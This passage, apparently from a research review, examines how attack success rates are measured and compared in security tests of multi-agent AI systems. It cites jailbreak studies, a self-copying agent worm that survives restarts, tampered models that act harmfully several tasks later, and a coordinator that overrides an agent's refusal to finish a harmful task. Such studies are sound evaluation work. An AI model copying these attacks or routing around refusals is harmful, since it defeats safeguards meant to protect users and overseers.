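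The acceptable rate also depends on how often the system will face an attack. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for multi-agent systems, reports the usual attack success rate and a second score that estimates the chance of succeeding in all of *k* independent trials. For a task with *n* trials and *c* successes, the score is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. If success means withstanding an attack, a system that withstands 19 of 20 attacks scores 95% for one trial, 75% for five and 50% for ten. A system with a true 5% failure rate would have a 0.6% chance of withstanding 100 attacks in a row.

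Low limits are hard to verify. If a system completes 60 tasks without a harmful result, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a harmful result. INFA-Guard's tests, which seem to have used 60 tasks each, could not have shown that a system was safe enough to trust with irreversible actions, even if no agent had failed.

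Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators name the property they want to protect and check what happened downstream before assigning a risk to the whole system. A limit written that way might be "private files leave the system in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks under attack". It would apply equally to systems of 8 agents or 800, and a tester could check it by looking at which files left the system.

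## When figures from different studies can be compared

In their September 2026 review, Yang and colleagues conclude that attack success rates from different studies can be compared, ranked or averaged only if the definitions match. Two multi-agent systems can both have a rate of 60% for different reasons. The review covers 44 works whose main contribution is to test the security of such systems. Thirteen of them calculate an attack success rate themselves, and they differ both in what they count and in what they call a success.

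### Naming the unit

Yang and colleagues propose putting the unit into the name, as in per-agent ASR, per-message ASR or per-run ASR. Instead of "per-agent" they write "per-principal", where a principal is any participant that the others can address separately. A paper should also state which event counts as a success, how the researchers ran the test and how they verified the result.

The unit counted can change the attack success rate a great deal. In the eight-agent example, suppose that in round 1 agent 5 reads one message from each of two attackers, while agents 1 and 2 read one attacker message each. Only agent 5 switches to C. If a message counts as successful when its reader switches, two of the four messages succeed, and the per-message rate is 50%. One of the five ordinary agents switches, so the per-agent rate is 20%. If those five agents then vote, B wins four to one, so the attack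 fails and the per-run rate is zero.

Readers often can't convert one unit into another, partly because only 18 of the 44 works state exactly how many agents took part. Most of the researchers could probably have reported a second unit with little extra work, since 20 of the works recorded full traces of each run and another 20 recorded individual agents' messages or actions.

The review also covers whether an attack works differently on a group than on a single agent. If it works just as well on one agent, testing it on eight shows little about groups. Twenty-one of the works test attacks that have a single-agent version, but only six run that version for comparison.

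*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 harmful browser tasks, first as a single agent and then as a team in which a coordinator handed steps to specialists. The single agent completed 10 of the tasks and a team with two specialists completed 38. On 42 harmless tasks, the team completed only one more than the single agent, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the increase in harmful tasks completed.

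For the eight-agent example, the single-agent version would give one agent the question and the three attackers' arguments. If that agent switched to C as often as the ordinary agents in the group do, the discussion would have added nothing to the attack. Other attacks, such as collusion, need more than one agent and so have no single-agent version. For those, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and changing the relationship under study, for example by removing links. Of the 36 works that test such attacks, 12 do this.

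### Two conditions for a comparison

Figures from different studies may not be comparable even if they have the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers routinely compare attack success rates that are not comparable. Their examples are jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate measures its quantity accurately.

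One study reported that, against Llama 2 13B, the jailbreak Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival, GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and a classifier then chose the most promising one. GCG collected only one response per request. If each response independently has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two figures therefore don't show which jailbreak is better.

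Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The other study had reported 31% with one response per request, and 88% for the most successful of 17 jailbreaks, which had about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone may explain most of that jailbreak's success.

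Those 160 requests also raise a problem of validity, because one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without doing any harm. The judge can also introduce error. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more harmful responses on the second.

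### The same defence in two papers

The agent-level rates for G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard come closer to meeting these conditions than most. Both papers apparently count ordinary agents that answer wrongly, and both report the rate after round 3. Both also tested G-Safeguard under prompt attack on CSQA with GPT-4o-mini agents, so their figures for the same defence can be set side by side:

| Test | No defence | G-Safeguard | Points saved |
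|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chain | 45.93% | 27.50% | 18.43 |
| Wang and colleagues, random layout | 54.23% | 29.37% | 24.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues, apparently averaged over layouts | 59.3% | 31.7% | 27.6 |

Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of 23.3% for INFA-Guard, about four points below the 27.5% in G-Safeguard's own paper. In their test, where both defences faced the same conditions, the gap was about eight points.

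The same defence lowers the attack success rate by 18 to 28 points depending on the test, so subtracting each test's undefended rate does not make the figures comparable. The tests used different layouts and probably different questions. With only about 60 questions per test, chance could also account for much of the variation.

Two agent-level rates are comparable only if the studies count the same agents, define failure the same way and report the same round. The studies also need similar questions, models and layouts, the same proportion of attackers, and the same order of answering. Running both defences on one set of tasks is usually easier than checking all of this.

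### What five studies count

Figures from studies of different attacks are much harder to compare. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents in 300 hostile scenarios, 50 for each of six attacks. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single agent whose underlying model the attackers had tampered with, so that harm could surface several tasks later. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, the harmful request comes from the user, so there is no attacker inside the system.

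| Study | Unit | Success event | Attempts | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, G-Safeguard | One agent's answer to one task | The answer is wrong, or the agent goes along with a harmful action | Not stated; the chain rates on CSQA fit 320 answers | 45.9% without the defence, 27.5% with it (CSQA, chain, GPT-4o-mini) |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, TAMAS | One run of a four-agent team | Depends on the attack: use of a planted tool, misleading output or a failed task | 50 runs per attack for each model and team design | 82% for impersonating an authority, in the design where agents choose who goes next |
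| Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm | One trial against one agent, with up to three attempts | The attack survives in the agent's settings, runs after a restart and passes itself on | 2,250 trials | 63% |
| Hagag and colleagues, *Architecture Matters* | One run on one harmful request | The system completes the harmful task | 100 browser, 160 coding and 44 desktop tasks | 10% for one agent, 38% with two specialists (browser, GPT-4o) |
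| Zhang and colleagues, SynChain | One chain of one to five tasks | The harmful action happens at the last task | 30 chains per condition | About 99% for one task, 1% for five |

AgentWorm's 63% and G-Safeguard's 27.5% are both called attack success rates but have almost nothing else in common. Even within one row, a small change to the counting rule can change the figure a lot. TAMAS counts an attack by two colluding agents as successful only if both use the planted tool. With GPT-4o agents taking fixed turns, both did so in 6% of runs, but at least one of the two did in 48%.

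For Llama-3.1-8B in the same design, the published figures are 34% for both agents and 20% for at least one. The first figure can't be higher than the second if they describe the same event in the same runs. The 34% comes from a judge model's scoring, while the 20% seems to come from records of tool use, so the two methods probably disagreed about some runs.

The number of attempts affects the success rate in AgentWorm, as it does for jailbreaks. Averaged over the five models, the attack succeeded in 46% of trials at the first attempt and in 63% within three. Retries also changed the gaps between models. The success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 was six points higher than against GLM-5 at the first attempt (54% and 48%) and 22 points higher within three (78% and 56%).

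Requiring all three steps also leaves some of the spread uncounted. Agents running on Kimi-K2.5 passed the attack on in 55% of trials, but all three steps succeeded in only 40%, so 15% of trials counted as failures even though the agent spread the attack. The paper's outbreak forecast multiplies the 40% by five contacts to estimate that each infected agent would infect two others. Using 55% would give 2.75.

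SynChain's low rate for long chains also depends on how it defines success. SynChain's formal definition requires the harmful action to happen at the last task and no earlier, so a five-task attack that caused harm at the third task would not count as a success. The 6,480 executions reported for the main evaluation are individual tasks. Each chain produces one success or failure, so the evaluation has 3,240 outcomes.

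### Where an attack stops

Hagag and colleagues sort every run into one of four outcomes. The system may refuse while planning, refuse after one agent has handed work to another, take at least one harmful action without finishing, or complete the harmful task. Here are four of their GPT-4o results, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks:

| Test and system | Refused while planning | Refused later | Some harm, unfinished | Completed |
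|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, one agent | 30 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Desktop, coordinator and one executor | 32 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Coding, coordinator and one executor | 76 | 22 | 25 | 37 |
| Coding, coordinator and three specialists | 22 | 62 | 38 | 38 |

Each desktop system completed two of the 44 harmful tasks, a rate of 4.5%. But the single agent took some harmful action on ten tasks, compared with five for the pair of agents. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, though it would matter if each action were irreversible.

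The two coding systems also look alike if we count only completed tasks (37 and 38 of 160). But the coordinator refused 76 requests in the first system and only 22 in the second, where the specialists stopped 62 of the remaining 138. A developer who replaced those specialists with more obedient ones could make the second system much more dangerous, and the completion rate does not show this risk.

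The specialists stopped 45% of what reached them, compared with 26% for the single executor. That doesn't prove the specialists were more careful, because the first coordinator had probably already refused the most obviously harmful requests.

Finer categories also make labelling errors more likely. When Hagag and colleagues spot-checked a tenth of the logs they had not already reviewed, they disagreed with 7% of the labels. That error rate would affect about 11 of the 160 coding tasks, too few to explain the fall in planning refusals but enough to obscure smaller differences.

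*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) divides successful attacks further. In some, an agent refused, but the coordinator ignored the refusal and found another way to finish the task. More often, no agent recognised the harm. Making refusals binding would fix only the first problem.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting figures for each stage in any study that makes claims about how an attack spreads. A single overall rate doesn't show whether the first agent blocked an attack or the attack passed through several agents before another blocked it. They add that a record of the stages doesn't prove what caused what, and that researchers should test a suspected path by replaying the run or removing a step.

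### Ranking defences with one number

Stage-by-stage results take more work to label and can be hard to act on. Someone developing a defence may test dozens of versions, and mostly needs to know whether the latest is better than the last. If the tasks, agents, attackers and scoring stay the same, they can find this out with little work by comparing a single rate for each version. On multiple-choice questions, a program can calculate that rate from an answer key.

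Several of the measure's faults also matter less when ranking defences. Counting attackers that always fail changes every figure but not the order of the defences. The same is true of a judge that makes the same errors on every defence, as long as it flags real failures more often than sound answers.

The measure works well in Zhou and colleagues' CSQA test with GPT-4o-mini. INFA-Guard ranks first, G-Safeguard second and no defence last on both the share of failing agents and the task success rate.

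Choosing one rate in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Hagag and colleagues' results cover 13 system designs, three environments and four outcomes, so a careless or dishonest reader could find support in them for almost any design. For the same reason, clinical researchers name a primary outcome before a trial begins.

A ranking of defences can still be wrong if a defence changes what the measure counts. After one round on MMLU, Challenger and Inspector lowered both the share of failing agents and task success. Replacing attackers with copies, or rewriting replies in a way that affects the judge, can also favour one defence over another.

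A ranking may also hold only for the set-up that produced it. In Hagag and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o teams of four specialists, teams arranged in a star completed 31% of harmful browser tasks, compared with 16% for teams in a chain and 7% for teams whose agents talked directly to each other. On coding tasks, the star teams had the lowest rate, at 17.5%, compared with 42.5% for the chain teams and 20.6% for the teams whose agents talked directly.

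A single score is harder to defend when it mixes security with usefulness. TAMAS combines a safety score and a score for harmless tasks into an "effective robustness score". Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with fixed turns and Mixtral-8x7B with flexible turns have similar combined scores, 25.9 and 26.3, but their safety scores are 54.5 and 22.0, and their scores for harmless tasks are 17.0 and 32.7. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting security and usefulness separately.

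### A reporting example

The following invented test of a defence for the eight-agent system uses one main rate but gives readers enough to interpret it:

| Item | What the researchers state |
|---|---|
| Measure | Per-agent ASR after round 3 |
| Unit | One ordinary agent's answer to one question |
| Counted agents | Agents 1 to 5, including any that the defence isolates |
| Exclusions | Attackers (agents 6, 7 and 8) and any copies that the defence adds |
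| Success event for the attack | A counted agent gives a wrong or unreadable answer, scored before the defence rewrites it |
| Tasks | The same 200 multiple-choice questions in all three runs, one conversation per question |
| Rounds | Round 0 and three rounds of messages, with all agents answering at once |
| No-defence run | The same attack with the defence switched off |
| No-attack run | No defence, and honest agents in the attackers' places |
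| Task result | Majority vote of agents 1 to 5 |
| Uncertainty | 95% margins that treat each question as one unit |

The researchers would also name the model and publish the layout and the attackers' instructions. *Kaer* (2026), which tests a defence for teams led by a coordinator, uses a similar pairing. Its attack trials replace one honest agent with a malicious one and leave the task and the rest of the system unchanged. It also runs each combination of task and attack five times, which would show how much results vary from one conversation to the next.

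| Result | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing agents, round 0 | 18.0% | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Round 1 | 17.1% | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| Round 2 | 16.5% | 41.2% | 22.9% |
| Round 3 | 16.2% ± 4.6 | 47.4% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 5.1 |
| Failed tasks, round 3 | 15.0% ± 4.9 | 47.0% ± 6.9 | 21.0% ± 5.6 |
| Questions with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 agents wrong, round 3 | 150, 14, 6, 4, 6, 20 | 70, 20, 16, 14, 20, 60 | 132, 16, 10, 6, 8, 28 |

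The attack raised the share of failing agents by 31.2 percentage points, and the defence prevented 24.8 of them. The remaining 6.4 points have a margin of error of ±6.9 if we treat the runs as separate samples, so we can't tell whether the defence removed the attack's whole effect. Comparing the runs question by question would probably narrow that margin.

All this could fit in one sentence of an abstract: "After three rounds, 22.6% of ordinary agents answered wrongly with the defence, compared with 47.4% without it and 16.2% without an attack."

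Readers can use the last row of the results to work out rates for other definitions. If an attack counts as successful whenever at least one ordinary agent fails, the per-run rate is 34% with the defence, 65% without it and 25% with no attack. If the three attackers also vote and every wrong agent chooses C, the defended group loses the vote on 26% of questions and ties on another 8%.
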